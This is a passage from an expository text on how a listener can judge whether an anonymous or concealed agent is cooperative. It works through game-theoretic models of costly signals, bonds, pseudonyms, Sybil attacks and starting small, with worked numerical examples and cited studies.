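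In the model, working with someone who dislikes the speaker is worth 0, and working with a dissimilar person who has no opinion of the speaker is worth 1. Being liked by a similar partner adds β to what that partner is worth. The chance that a random partner is similar is s, and γ is the chance that a similar person understands a covert signal, relative to an open one. When people can't choose their partners, covert signals do better if (1 − s)/s is greater than β(1 − γ). For example, if one person in four is similar and similar people understand covert signals half as often as open ones, the left side is 3, so covert signals do better when β is less than 6. When people can choose from several partners, open signals do better in a wider range of cases.

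The model by Smaldino and colleagues gives a cooperative agent a sensible reason to hide its politics, religion or nationality from a stranger. But it assumes a population that has already dealt with its free-riders, in which nobody gains by refusing to cooperate. People in the model hide how well they would get on with a partner. A listener who worries about exploitation can't assume that a concealed agent is hiding only this.

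### What concealment does to the odds

A good reason for hiding does less than it may seem to support an agent's request that the listener join today. Buried signals help only after someone discovers them, anonymous contributions are evidence about a group rather than one agent, and covert hints rely on partners being honest. An honest agent may show no evidence because providing it is too burdensome or because none exists, but explaining the absence doesn't supply the evidence. Even if cooperative agents and exploiters had equally good reasons to hide, hiding would leave the listener's initial odds that the agent is cooperative unchanged.

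In the running example, suppose that 90% of exploiters conceal themselves. If 30% of cooperative agents also do, the likelihood ratio for concealment is 1/3, and her odds that the agent is cooperative fall from 4:1 to 4:3. If 70% of cooperative agents conceal themselves, the ratio is 7/9 and the odds fall to about 3.1:1, just above her threshold of 3:1.

| Cooperative agents who conceal themselves | Exploiters who conceal themselves | Chance that a concealed agent is cooperative | Average gain from joining it |
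|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 0.57 | −7.1 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.757 | +0.3 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.737 | −0.5 |

She should decline in the first case and join in the second. The reasons agents have for hiding help her judge which case is closer to her own. In a market where sellers give their names every day without coming to harm, fewer than 30% of cooperative agents may hide. On a forum for people who report their employers' crimes, more than 70% may. Agents who identify themselves are also more likely to be cooperative when few cooperative agents hide, with odds of 28 to 1 in the first case and 12 to 1 in the second.

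### How an exploiter borrows the excuse

An exploiter can copy an honest agent's reason for hiding as easily as it copies a promise. Suppose 800 cooperative agents and 200 exploiters make offers, and 70% of the cooperative agents and 90% of the exploiters conceal themselves. That makes 560 concealed cooperative agents and 180 concealed exploiters. Half of the concealed cooperative agents truthfully explain that a former employer would sue them, and the other half give no reason.

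If no exploiter used this explanation, the listener could safely join every agent who gave it. All 180 exploiters would then start giving it, and the odds that an agent who gave it was cooperative would be only 280 to 180, or about 1.6 to 1. She should then decline those agents and join the ones who give no reason, so the exploiters would stop giving one too. Exploiters gain nothing by switching again only if she joins both groups, which requires the exploiters to be split almost evenly between the two. The odds that an agent is cooperative are then about 3.1 to 1 whether or not it explains itself, so the explanation gives her almost no information.

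If she is willing to join concealed agents, more exploiters also have a reason to hide. In the example, 10% of exploiters had been dealing under their own names, where a victim could find them. By hiding, they can make the same gain with less risk of punishment. Once all of them hide, the chance that a concealed agent is cooperative falls to 0.737, as in the last row of the table, and she should decline. The 560 cooperative agents with real reasons to hide would then lose their deals. She should also stop joining concealed agents if new exploiters raise the share of exploiters among all agents from 20% to 21%, even if nobody's habits of concealment change.

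She can still check whether an excuse fits what the agent is hiding. Fear of a former employer explains why an agent withholds its name, but not why it won't say whether it is a person, a company or a program. Suppose that among agents who hide their names, 10% of the cooperative ones and 20% of the exploiters also won't say which they are. A refusal then halves the odds that the agent is cooperative, to about 1.6 to 1, and she should decline. An answer raises the odds only to about 3.5 to 1, and less if exploiters learn to answer, since a concealed agent can lie about what it is.

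## What makes a signal of cooperative intent hard to fake?

An exploiter copies a promise or an excuse because it loses nothing by doing so, but it has no reason to copy an act if it would lose more than it could gain from the listener's trust. Economists call such an act a costly signal. In 1973 Michael Spence worked out that a costly signal is informative when sending it is worthwhile for the type of agent the listener is looking for but not for the other type.

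Spence's example was education. Suppose that half of all workers produce 1 and the other half produce 2, and that employers can't tell them apart. A certificate costs a less able worker 1.5 in effort and money and an able worker 0.75, and it doesn't make either of them more productive. Employers pay 2 to workers who have one and 1 to workers who don't. The extra 1 in pay is more than a certificate costs an able worker but less than it costs a less able one, so only able workers get certificates, and employers are right to think that workers who have them are able. The able workers would still be better off if certificates did not exist, because they keep only 1.25 after paying for theirs, and employers with no way to tell workers apart would pay everyone the average of 1.5.

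### Spence's condition in the joint project

Even a small difference in how hard the certificate is to earn can be enough to tell the two kinds of worker apart, because both gain the same amount from looking able. In the joint project, the signal must be much harder for an exploiter to send than for a cooperative agent, because the exploiter gains 20 if the listener believes it and the cooperative agent gains only 8.

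Suppose the agent burns money in front of the listener to show that it is serious. A cooperative agent would burn at most 8 to get her to join, but an exploiter would burn up to 20, so no sum that a cooperative agent would burn will deter exploiters. If she saw an agent burn 12, she should decline, because only an exploiter would find that worthwhile.

A signal can separate cooperative agents from exploiters only if exploiters lose more by sending it. Suppose an exploiter loses k times as much as a cooperative agent. To deter exploiters, the signal must make them lose at least 20, so the cooperative agent has to lose at least 20/k, and it will not accept a loss of more than 8.

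| How many times as much the signal costs an exploiter (k) | Least a cooperative agent must spend | Most it will spend | Can the signal separate the types? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | No |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | No |
| 2.5 | 8 | 8 | Only just |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | Yes |

When 80% of agents are cooperative, the listener joins everyone, so a cooperative agent has no reason to give up part of its payoff to send a signal. But if 30% of cooperative agents and 90% of exploiters hide, the odds that a concealed agent is cooperative fall to 4 to 3. The listener then declines all concealed agents, and the cooperative ones among them earn nothing. A signal that reduced a cooperative agent's payoff by 5 and an exploiter's by 20 would let each of these cooperative agents keep 3.

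Signals with a high k tend to be by-products of honest conduct. A trader who has kept honest accounts for ten years can show them in an afternoon, while an exploiter would have to invent ten years of invoices and make them match the records of suppliers whom the listener might call. Other expensive signals reflect traits other than cooperative intent. A lavish office shows wealth because a rich agent can easily afford one, but a rich agent can still be an exploiter.

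The cost of a forgery also has to be counted per listener, because the same forgery can be reused. If forging the accounts costs an exploiter 100 and it gains 20 from each listener it deceives, using them on one listener loses it 80, so she can rely on them. If it shows the same accounts to ten listeners, it spends 10 on each and has a net gain of 10 from each. A concealed agent can reuse a forgery more safely than a named one, because its victims can't easily find out that they met the same agent. A listener is therefore better off asking for something that the agent has to produce anew for her.

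### Why cost alone is not evidence

Biologists have argued about whether a signal is honest because it burdens the animal that sends it since 1975, when Amotz Zahavi tried to explain why peahens prefer males with extravagant tails. A long tail makes a male easier for predators to catch, and Zahavi proposed that females value it as a handicap because only a high-quality male could carry it and survive. He later argued that signals evolve to be wasteful, that the waste keeps them honest, and that this handicap principle holds for every kind of signal in nature.

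In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which males choose how much to invest in a display. In the model, displays reliably indicate quality if each increase in investment reduces a low-quality male's survival and reproduction more than a high-quality male's. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right, and most biologists came to agree.

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model supports a different idea from the handicap principle. Males in the model waste nothing. Each invests as much as is worthwhile for a male in his condition, and natural selection keeps the costs down. They also cite theoretical work showing that the costs honest signallers actually incur are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. They find no support for the handicap principle in theory or in experiments, and want biologists to retire it.

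The joint project illustrates both halves of that claim. Cost isn't sufficient, because the listener would learn nothing if every agent burned 7. It also isn't necessary. Suppose that an inspection costs a cooperative agent nothing, since it has nothing to conceal, but would cost an exploiter 25 in faked records. Exploiters would refuse the inspection to avoid paying the 25, so only cooperative agents would agree to it and nobody would pay anything.

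A signal can also be honest when both types give up the same amount to send it, if the honest type gains more from the listener's response. Hungry chicks and well-fed chicks may spend the same energy on a loud call, but food is worth more to the hungry ones, so only they may find it worth calling. If a cooperative agent needed the joint project enough to value it at 30, and an exploiter still gained 20, burning 25 would separate them. In the running example the exploiter gains more, as in most frauds, since people commit fraud to get more than an honest partner would.

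Part of the dispute in biology is about the term "handicap principle", which Penn and Számadó say researchers use both for Zahavi's claim and for Grafen's model. A biologist who means only the model could therefore accept much of their criticism and keep the term. They are right on the question that matters to a listener. Before she treats what an agent gave up as evidence of cooperative intent, she needs to estimate what an exploiter would have had to give up to send the same signal, and what it stood to gain.

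A signal can carry some information even when sending it harms the sender too little to deter all dishonest use. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, used computer simulations of a game in which one animal can ask another for help and may exaggerate its need. When either kind of signal could evolve, the animals were far more likely to evolve signals that were partly honest and less harmful to the sender than signals that were fully honest and more harmful.

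Something similar can happen in the joint project. Suppose 400 cooperative agents and 300 exploiters make concealed offers, and sending a signal reduces a cooperative agent's payoff by 2 and an exploiter's by 8. If the listener joined every agent that sent the signal, all the exploiters would send it too, and she would have to stop. The two sides can settle at a point where all 400 cooperative agents and about 133 exploiters send the signal, and she joins 40% of the senders. An exploiter that sends it then gains 8 on average, which only offsets the reduction, while a cooperative agent comes out 1.2 ahead. The signal raises the listener's odds that an agent is cooperative from 4 to 3 up to 3 to 1, but enough exploiters copy it to keep those odds at her trust threshold, so on average she gains nothing by joining.

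### How taxi drivers screen strangers

Taxi drivers have to judge strangers many times a day, and a mistake can kill them. In *Streetwise* (2005), the sociologists Gambetta and Hamill describe how drivers in Belfast and New York do it. Drivers in Belfast feared sectarian gunmen and passengers who ran off without paying, while those in New York feared armed robbers. At least 250 drivers of New York's livery cabs, which passengers usually order by phone, were murdered between 1990 and May 2002. Gambetta and Hamill interviewed 45 drivers in Belfast and 63 in New York. They also spoke to passengers and, in Belfast, to ten people who had run off without paying and three who had robbed drivers.

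They hypothesized that drivers apply Spence's condition without having heard of it, trusting a sign only if an honest passenger can manage to show it and a villain can't. Drivers often called their judgement a gut feeling, but the signs they described fit the hypothesis fairly well. A smile, a business suit or a skullcap did not reassure them, because any criminal could wear one. These signs became persuasive when combined with others that are harder to arrange, such as a business address for the man in the suit or a synagogue for the man in the skullcap. Each extra sign makes the disguise harder to pull off, because a robber has to get all of them right.

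According to Möllering's (2006) review of the book, the drivers preferred older passengers to younger ones, women to men, people alone to groups, people they knew to strangers, and callers to people who hailed them in the street. They liked passengers who were calm, candid and absorbed in their own affairs, and were wary of those who asked a lot of questions. They also preferred white passengers to black ones and, in Belfast, passengers of their own religion. Some signs depended heavily on the place. Drivers in Belfast were suspicious of passengers who were sober on a Saturday night, and in New York teenage girls were among the passengers drivers dreaded most.

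The Times Literary Supplement's *Entry Points*, another review, reports that drivers usually refused a passenger only after two or three bad signs, partly because they lose money on every fare they turn down. A simple example shows why this can be sensible. Suppose a driver starts from odds of 200 to 1 that a passenger is safe and refuses when they fall below 40 to 1. If each bad sign is twice as common among robbers as among safe passengers, each one halves the odds. They fall to 100 to 1 after one sign, 50 to 1 after two and 25 to 1 after three, so he refuses at the third.

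This harms honest people who happen to show the bad signs. Lawrence Otis Graham, a black academic, took to waving a copy of the *Wall Street Journal* at cabs. A robber could buy the same newspaper, so it shouldn't completely reassure a careful driver, but it may persuade him to stop, and then the passenger can answer questions and show better evidence. An honest concealed agent may have the same reason to write a polite and detailed first message. An exploiter could write the same message, so it shouldn't persuade the listener to join, but without it she might never ask the questions whose answers could persuade her.

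The study is better evidence of which signs drivers look for than of how well those signs work. Drivers rarely find out whether a passenger they refused was dangerous, as The Times Literary Supplement notes, and the ones who made the worst mistakes could not be interviewed. Möllering objects that even combined, the signs separated good passengers from bad ones imperfectly, so the theory doesn't explain how drivers come to accept the remaining risk. The odds partly explain it, since a driver who needs odds of 40 to 1 that a passenger is safe can reasonably stop for one at 50 to 1, but they don't explain why he feels able to stop.

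In *Sharing the knowledge*, Harman objects that the book ignores how safe Belfast's black cabs are for their drivers. He says criminal gangs take protection money from the cabs and beat passengers who cheat the drivers. If he is right, some passengers pay their fares out of fear, whatever signs they show. Harman gives no figures, and most of the Belfast drivers in the study worked for private-hire firms, so his point probably affects only part of the evidence.

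A listener can't use the drivers' best methods on a concealed agent, because those methods rely on age, sex, a familiar face and an address, all parts of the identity that the agent withholds. The agent can still supply the equivalent of the smile and the suit. The listener also can't interpret its oddities as a local driver would, because she doesn't know where it comes from and so doesn't know what is normal there.

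### The secret handshake

Cooperative agents could try to recognise one another by a mark that reveals nothing else about them. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, studied what happens when a few individuals with such a mark appear in a population that has settled into a poor outcome. Showing the mark carries no penalty, and those who have it cooperate with anyone else who shows it and treat everyone else as the rest of the population does. Biologists and economists call this the secret handshake.

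Suppose everyone in the stag hunt of Artemis and Calliope hunts rabbits. A newcomer with the mark hunts rabbits with unmarked partners and gets 7, like everyone else. With a marked partner, she hunts stag and gets 9. She never does worse than the others and sometimes does better, so the mark spreads until everyone hunts stag. A rabbit hunter who copied the mark would get 8 from marked partners, less than the 9 she would get by hunting stag with them.

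In a prisoner's dilemma, a shirker gains by faking a signal of cooperative intent. In Farrell and Rabin's joint enterprise, each partner either works hard or shirks. The first workers to carry a mark signaling cooperation get 7 from each other and 6 from everyone else, so they spread. Then a shirker copies the mark and gets 8 from each of them. Copies multiply until the mark no longer distinguishes anyone, and the workers who still rely on it do worst.

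Cooperation may return when someone invents a new signal. *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma* adds a handshake, a signal that may lower the sender's payoff, to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this model, the population cooperates some of the time even when new strategies appear only very rarely.

The joint project resembles the prisoner's dilemma because an exploiter that learns the handshake gains 20. A password from a private forum may therefore be good evidence when the members first agree on it but poor evidence a year later. A listener relying on it needs to know how many people have learned it since then and whether any of them would gain by passing it on.

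Groups can make a mark harder to fake by policing it. In Derry, where more than two-thirds of the roughly 1,500 taxis were illegal in 2001, a trade body proposed that honest firms all display the same logo, with one number for the firm and another for the driver. A fraud could paint the logo on his car, but passengers and other drivers could check the numbers. The numbers would make the mark more reliable by tying it to an identity, so a driver who needed to stay anonymous could not use it.

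### Sunk costs and tied hands

Certificates, passengers' signs and handshakes are meant to show what an agent is like, but a pledge can also work by changing what the agent would gain from bad behaviour. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions credible to other states. They can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands, for example by making a public commitment that their own citizens would punish them for abandoning.

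A leader loses a sunk cost whatever he does next, but a leader whose hands are tied loses something only if he breaks his word. In the joint project, an agent that burns 6 has lost 6 whether it behaves or not, so an exploiter will still exploit. If the agent instead promises in public, under its own name, and would lose 15 in reputation by breaking the promise, an exploiter would get 5 by exploiting and 8 by behaving. It would therefore behave, and nobody would have lost anything by the promise.

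In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never send one and then fail to follow through. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops combines both kinds. It costs money whatever happens, and it changes what the leader will want to do later by making victory more likely if war comes. When Slantchev built both effects into a model, bluffing became possible. A listener should be similarly careful with an expensive act that also improves the agent's position. If an agent spends 6 on studying her computer systems and offers this as proof of commitment, the money is gone, but what the agent has learned might raise its gain from exploiting her from 20 to 30.

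A sunk cost can still signal cooperative intent when the agent is anonymous, because nobody has to find the agent afterwards. The listener must be able to confirm that this agent bore the cost, and the signal helps her only if it would have cost an exploiter at least 2.5 times as much as a cooperative agent. Pledges that depend on an audience don't work, because the audience can't blame an agent it can't identify. A concealed agent can still commit itself by handing over something valuable in advance, to be returned if it cooperates.

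| Pledge | Loss if the agent behaves | Loss if it exploits | Does it work when nobody can find the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning 6 | 6 | 6 | It still costs the agent 6, but exploiters will pay it too |
| A public promise worth 15 in reputation | 0 | 15 | No |
| A deposit of 15 with a third party | 0 | 15 | Yes |

### Hostages and bonds

Rulers once secured treaties by handing over relatives as hostages. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling treated the hostage as a general way of making a promise credible. In one of his examples, a kidnapper wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim wants to promise silence but can't make the promise believable. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him, so that the secret serves as the hostage.

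A bond is a hostage in the form of money or property, which the agent forfeits if it breaks its word. If forfeiture is certain, any bond above 12 deters an exploiter, because 12 is its extra gain from exploiting. A bond of 15 therefore works as well as a loss of 15 in reputation. The listener can then join and get 10 whatever the agent's type, even if her initial odds that the agent is cooperative are far below her threshold for joining.

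A bond doesn't help distinguish a cooperative agent from an exploiter that plans to behave only while bonded. Both are equally willing to post the bond, because both expect to behave and get it back, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Good conduct under the bond also has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the agent behaves through ten bonded deals and then suggests doing the eleventh without a bond, the other party should judge that deal by their original odds that the agent is cooperative rather than this kind of exploiter.

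A bond of less than 12 will not deter an exploiter, but it can still help the person deciding whether to join the agent if she receives the forfeited money. With a bond of 10, she would lose 20 instead of 30 when exploited, so the probability of cooperation she needs before joining would fall from 0.75 to about 0.67. If 73.7% of concealed agents are cooperative, she could then join one and gain about 2 on average, whereas without the bond she would have to decline.

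Paying her the forfeited bond would give her a reason to accuse an honest agent. If she held a bond of 15 and also decided whether the agent had broken its word, she could collect 25 from a successful project instead of 10. A cooperative agent that expected this would lose 7 by taking part, so it would stay away. In 1983 the economist Oliver Williamson, writing about contracts between firms, illustrated the danger with a king choosing which of his two daughters to offer as a hostage. He loves them equally, but he should offer the ugly one rather than the beautiful one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. An agent can likewise deposit something that it values but nobody else can use, such as the only key to its own archive.

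A bond needs a holder whom both sides trust and can find. If the agent proposes an escrow service that the listener has never heard of, the service may belong to the agent, and she still has to find out who runs it. The holder doesn't need to know who the agent is, but it must keep the bond until the listener could have discovered a breach. If the agent could copy her customer list and sell it a year later, a bond returned after a month won't protect her.

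Someone also has to judge whether the agent broke its word, and the judge will make mistakes. Suppose the judge recognises a real breach with probability m and wrongly finds one with probability f. A bond of B then costs an exploiting agent mB on average and a well-behaved one fB. An exploiter will behave if (m − f)B is more than 12, and a cooperative agent will take part if fB is less than 8. With m at 0.9 and f at 0.1, any bond between 15 and 80 meets both conditions. With m at 0.6 and f at 0.3, no bond meets both, because it would have to be above 40 to restrain exploiters and below about 27 to keep cooperative agents. In general, a suitable bond exists only if the judge is more than 2.5 times as likely to find a breach when there was one as when there wasn't. A costly signal needs the same ratio for the same reason, since an unreliable judge makes the bond expensive for both types and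 the exploiter has 2.5 times as much to gain.

A concealed agent could offer its own name as a hostage. If exposure would reduce its payoff by 50, it could leave the name with a lawyer who will publish it only if the agent breaks its commitment. The lawyer has to check that the name belongs to the agent, since an exploiter would deposit someone else's.

The listener must also decide how large a bond to ask for, which is harder when she doesn't know what the agent is. The figure of 12 is based on an exploiter gaining 20. A rival company might gain 200 from learning about her business, and only a bond above 192 would deter it. If she asks for that much to be safe, she will turn away honest agents who don't have 192 to deposit, though some of them might agree to start with a smaller project. If she asks for 15, a rival will post the bond, exploit her and accept the loss.

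## Can trust be built step by step with someone who can vanish?

An agent with nothing to deposit can still give some security by dealing under a name it would not want to lose. This can be a pseudonym, a lasting name not tied to a known identity. The easier the name is to replace, the less security it gives. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who won sympathy in an online group by pretending to have an eating disorder. After the members found her out and drove her away, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and when that group banished her, she joined another. At last report, she was telling people that she was dying of AIDS.

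### Why newcomers pay dues

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a large community pairs off at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Both partners earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves for good and newcomers take their places. Everyone can look up what any name has done, but a player can freely switch to a new name and then look like any other newcomer.

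If names were permanent, the community could deter defection by punishing each defector once. Defecting gains a player 1 today, but in the next round he has to cooperate while his partner defects, which leaves him 2 worse off. When names are replaceable, he can avoid the punishment by taking a new one. In theory, the community could still deter everybody by threatening to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone defects. But people press the wrong key or lose their connection mid-game, and in a large community this happens almost every round, so cooperation would soon end by accident.

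A sturdier arrangement puts newcomers at a disadvantage in their first round. When a veteran with a clean record meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with probability q. A veteran then averages 1 + αq per round, and a newcomer averages 1 − 2q(1 − α) in his first round, so a new name is worth q(2 − α) less than an established one. A veteran gains 1 by cheating and returns for the next round with probability 1 − α, so cheating stops being worthwhile once (1 − α)(2 − α)q reaches 1. If a tenth of the players leave each round (α = 0.1), q has to be about 0.58. Newcomers then have an average payoff slightly below 0 in their first round, while veterans average 1.06.

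Each time a veteran takes his dues, the meeting is worth 1 to the pair instead of a possible 2. The community loses a share α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would bring, which is 5% when a tenth of the players leave each round and 11% when a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. Any arrangement has to make a new name worth less than an old one, and the least wasteful way is to transfer something from newcomers to veterans, even though some newcomers who have done nothing wrong then lose out because others might have.

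Real dues are usually milder than this. On eBay, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods but send them to a veteran at once. When people used the internet to trade cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send his card first.

In the joint project, an exploiter gains 12 more by exploiting than by behaving, so the dues for a new name must be at least 12 to deter an exploiter that plans to return under one. A cooperative agent that expects ten deals worth 8 each still gains after paying these dues, but one that wants a single deal would lose 4. These dues also don't deter an exploiter on its last deal, because it won't need another name. Friedman and Resnick's model leaves out this danger because its players never know in advance which round will be their last.

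### Fees, and names issued only once

A community could charge for each new name instead of mistreating newcomers. Unlike a bond, a fee doesn't need a judge to decide who has misbehaved. If the community divides the fees among its members, nothing is wasted in principle. But people who stay only briefly may not get their money back, and others may stay just to collect.

The larger difficulty is that money matters more to some people than to others. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round, so that a player who always cooperates can expect to earn about 10 in total, and suppose wealthy players mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor players do. The fee has to be about 111 to deter a wealthy player from cheating for a gain of 1. A poor player would never pay 111 to earn 10. A lower fee would let poor players in, but wealthy players could cheat and buy new names whenever they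 liked.

Friedman and Resnick prefer a remedy that limits each person to one pseudonym per community. An intermediary checks who is applying and issues the pseudonym without revealing whose it is. Cryptography can keep even the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. Players can still use ordinary names, but members defect against anyone who does. Honest players lose nothing by taking the once-only name, so a player who turns it down shows that he wants to be able to leave his record behind. In the model, this restores full cooperation, apart from mistakes, without excluding the poor.

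### One agent with many names

Limiting each person to one name also prevents a Sybil attack, in which someone forges several identities to subvert a reputation system. An exploiter could invent ten satisfied customers. If each good review were twice as likely for a cooperative agent as for an exploiter, ten independent reviews would multiply the listener's odds that the agent is cooperative by 1,024. But if half of all exploiters would write all ten reviews themselves, the ten together could at most double those odds.

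*Deception, Identity, and Security*, an article in Communications of the ACM, models such attacks as a signalling game. A sender is either cooperative or deceptive, and the receiver either trusts it or challenges it to give stronger proof of its identity. In the simulations, both sides gained 0.5 when the receiver trusted a cooperative sender, while a deceptive sender that won trust took 4 from the receiver. A receiver that issued a challenge lost 0.5, and a deceptive sender caught by it lost 4.

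On these figures, a receiver should trust a sender without a challenge only if the sender is more than 78% likely to be cooperative. Deception is no longer worthwhile once receivers challenge more than about 47% of senders. The article proposes requiring each identity to put something at risk whenever someone challenges it, so that ten false identities are harder to run than one. The method can also hurt honest agents, because hostile receivers can challenge one so often that it runs out of means to prove itself.

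The simulations followed 800 agents that copied successful strategies and sometimes tried new ones. Deception brought only short-lived advantages when agents shared a public database of strategies that others had verified as cooperative. But the deceivers gave up deception when it performed poorly. According to the article, an agent that did not care about its payoff could keep attacking indefinitely.

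### Starting small

A listener who can't rely on reviews can test the agent with a small deal first. Suppose the odds that a concealed agent is cooperative are 4 to 3, as they were when 30% of cooperative agents and 90% of exploiters hid. A full-sized deal would lose her 7.1 on average. If exploiters are so impatient that they take whatever they can get at once, she can start with a deal a tenth of the size, with every payoff reduced to match, and lose only 0.7 on average. Exploiters reveal themselves in that first deal, so she makes the full-sized deal only with cooperative agents. This second deal adds 5.7 on average, counting the cases where she stops after the first as zero. Her average gain over both deals is 5, whereas she would lose 1.4 on average if the first deal were also full-sized.

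By the same reasoning, she could expect to gain even if only one agent in ten were cooperative, as long as the first deal was smaller than about a twenty-sixth of full size. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, developed a model of this kind in which the partners are unsure of each other and decide together how much to put at stake. In a companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, he found that two good partners can reach cooperation however pessimistic they are about each other at the start.

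An agent that can vanish can also cheat and then start again with someone who has never heard of it. Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, studied communities where nobody knows a new partner's history. If every new relationship began with full cooperation, a cheat would lose nothing by changing partners. The early stage of a relationship therefore has to be unrewarding enough that nobody wants to repeat it.

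Suppose an exploiter values a payoff one round later at 80% of the same payoff today, and that staying honest in full-sized deals every round is worth 40 to it in total. If it exploits its partner, it gets 20 and starts again the next round, so it will stay honest only if a new start is worth no more than 25. If newcomers must wait two rounds before their first deal, a new start is worth 25.6, which is slightly too much. A three-round wait lowers the value to 20.5, and the exploiter stays honest. Friedman and Resnick point out that slow starts like this waste more than dues do, because nobody receives what the newcomer gives up.

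A custom like this is hard to maintain. Two strangers would both gain by skipping the wait as long as everyone else kept to it, but if every pair skipped it, the custom would disappear. In *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, Ghosh and Ray (2023) explain how habitual cheats solve this problem. If some strangers cheat at the first opportunity, each pair has its own reason to begin with a small test, whatever the rest of the community does. The cheats help the other players cooperate, but only if there are enough of them to make the test worthwhile.

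Ghosh and Ray find signs of such testing in countries where courts and credit records are weak. Lenders in the Chambar district of Pakistan gave new clients a "testing loan", and studies in Thailand, Vietnam and Madagascar found that terms improved the longer a business relationship lasted. This fits the theory, although a lender may also raise a client's loan limit because the client's business has grown.

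### The patient exploiter

The test with a deal a tenth of full size worked only because the exploiters were extremely impatient. A more patient one would behave in the small deal to reach the large one. Let s be the size of the first deal as a fraction of full size, and suppose one full deal follows if the agent behaves. Let δ be the value the exploiter places on a payoff in the second deal, as a fraction of the same payoff now. Exploiting the listener at once is worth 20s to it, while behaving first and then exploiting her in the full deal is worth 8s + 20δ. It therefore reveals itself in the first deal only if 20s > 8s + 20δ, which simplifies to s > 5δ/3.

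At a δ of 0.3, a first deal of just over half size exposes the exploiter, and the listener then loses about 15 instead of 30. With odds of 4 to 3 and exploiters of this kind, the two deals together are still worth about 2.1 to her on average. The test stops being worthwhile once δ passes 0.48, because the first deal then has to be more than 80% of full size. At a δ of 0.6 or more, even a full-size first deal would not expose the exploiter.

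She can do better by raising the stakes in several steps. An exploiter prefers to strike immediately if each deal is less than 0.6/δ times the size of the one before, because the next deal is then never worth waiting for.

| Value the exploiter puts on the next deal (δ) | First deal needed to expose it if a full deal follows | Increases needed to go from a tenth of full size to full size |
|---|---|---|
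| 0.1 | More than 17% of full size | 2 |
| 0.3 | More than 50% | 4 |
| 0.5 | More than 83% | 13 |
| 0.6 or more | None is large enough | No rising schedule works |

*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) describes the same trade-off for a manager who doesn't know whether a new worker will shirk. If she adds responsibilities quickly, a bad worker waits to shirk until more is at stake. Workers differ in how much they would gain by betraying her, and those who would gain most behave like the least patient. In equilibrium, she starts him on a small project and gradually increases its size to the maximum. Some cooperation is possible however many bad workers there are.

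The listener may also be tempted to speed up her plan after a few good deals make her feel safer, and an exploiter that foresees this has more reason to wait. Watson found that cooperators and exploiters can be told apart quickly when partners can commit to the best schedule, but not when they can renegotiate it. A listener who announces that she will raise the stakes by no more than a fifth each time therefore has to keep to that limit.

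She could instead make the exploiter value the next deal less. If δ is 0.5 and she truthfully says that a second deal will follow only half the time, δ effectively falls to 0.25. A first deal of 42% of full size, rather than 83%, would then be enough to expose the exploiter. But she would also give up half of her later deals with cooperative agents.

When exploiters differ in patience, good behaviour in a small deal is weak evidence. Suppose half of them have a δ of 0.1, half have a δ of 0.9, and the first deal is half size. The impatient half exploits her and the patient half behaves, so good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 2. It raises her odds from 4:3 to 8:3, still below her threshold of 3:1, so she should decline the full deal even though the agent has done everything she asked.

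Patient exploiters are less dangerous when the dealings have no known end. If full-sized deals continue indefinitely and δ is above 0.6, an exploiter gains more by cooperating every time than by betraying once, provided it can't start again elsewhere. Small deals expose impatient exploiters, so the greatest danger is a patient one that knows which deal will be its last.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that people understand the value of starting cautiously. Hua and Watson cite an experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan in which players knew very little about each other's motives. When the players could start with low stakes and raise them gradually, they did so and managed to build trust. The result supports using this method with human strangers, but it doesn't show how well the method would work against an agent prepared to wait for years.

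### An enemy that tells the truth

Sobel (1985) developed a theory of credibility in which someone has to decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain, and can judge that person's reliability only by their actions. A friend becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and useful information, but an enemy also has a reason to do this until they can gain more by exploiting the reputation they have built.

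In one of Sobel's models, the importance of each piece of information varies at random. In the joint project, suppose each deal is equally likely to be any size up to full size, δ is 0.5, and the listener keeps joining as long as the agent behaves. The relationship is then worth about 11.3 to an exploiter at the start of the next round, or 5.7 today. Exploiting a deal of size s brings the exploiter an extra 12s, so it behaves in any deal below about 47% of full size and exploits the listener in the first deal above that.

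A record of twenty honest deals, all smaller than 40% of full size, helps her predict the next deal of that size, but it doesn't help her determine whether she is dealing with this exploiter, because a cooperative agent would have the same record. When an agent with a long record of small deals suddenly proposes a large one, she should judge the proposal mainly by the agent's record in large deals, if it has any.

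Sobel also described a lender who can't tell whether a borrower is a friend or an enemy, and in that model the loans grow gradually. *Starting small to communicate* (2020) finds a similar pattern in repeated advice, but there the adviser is uncertain about the listener. It shows that when the listener's interests may conflict sharply with the adviser's, the stakes have to start low and rise.

### Cooperation with no names at all

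So far the listener has been able to recognise an agent while their dealings last. In the 1990s, the economists Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed that fear of contagion can sustain cooperation even among people who meet at random and never learn whom they have met. Each person cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against all later partners. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so in a community of 1,024 the effects of the first defection take at least ten rounds to reach everyone. A player who cares enough about those later rounds will not defect first.

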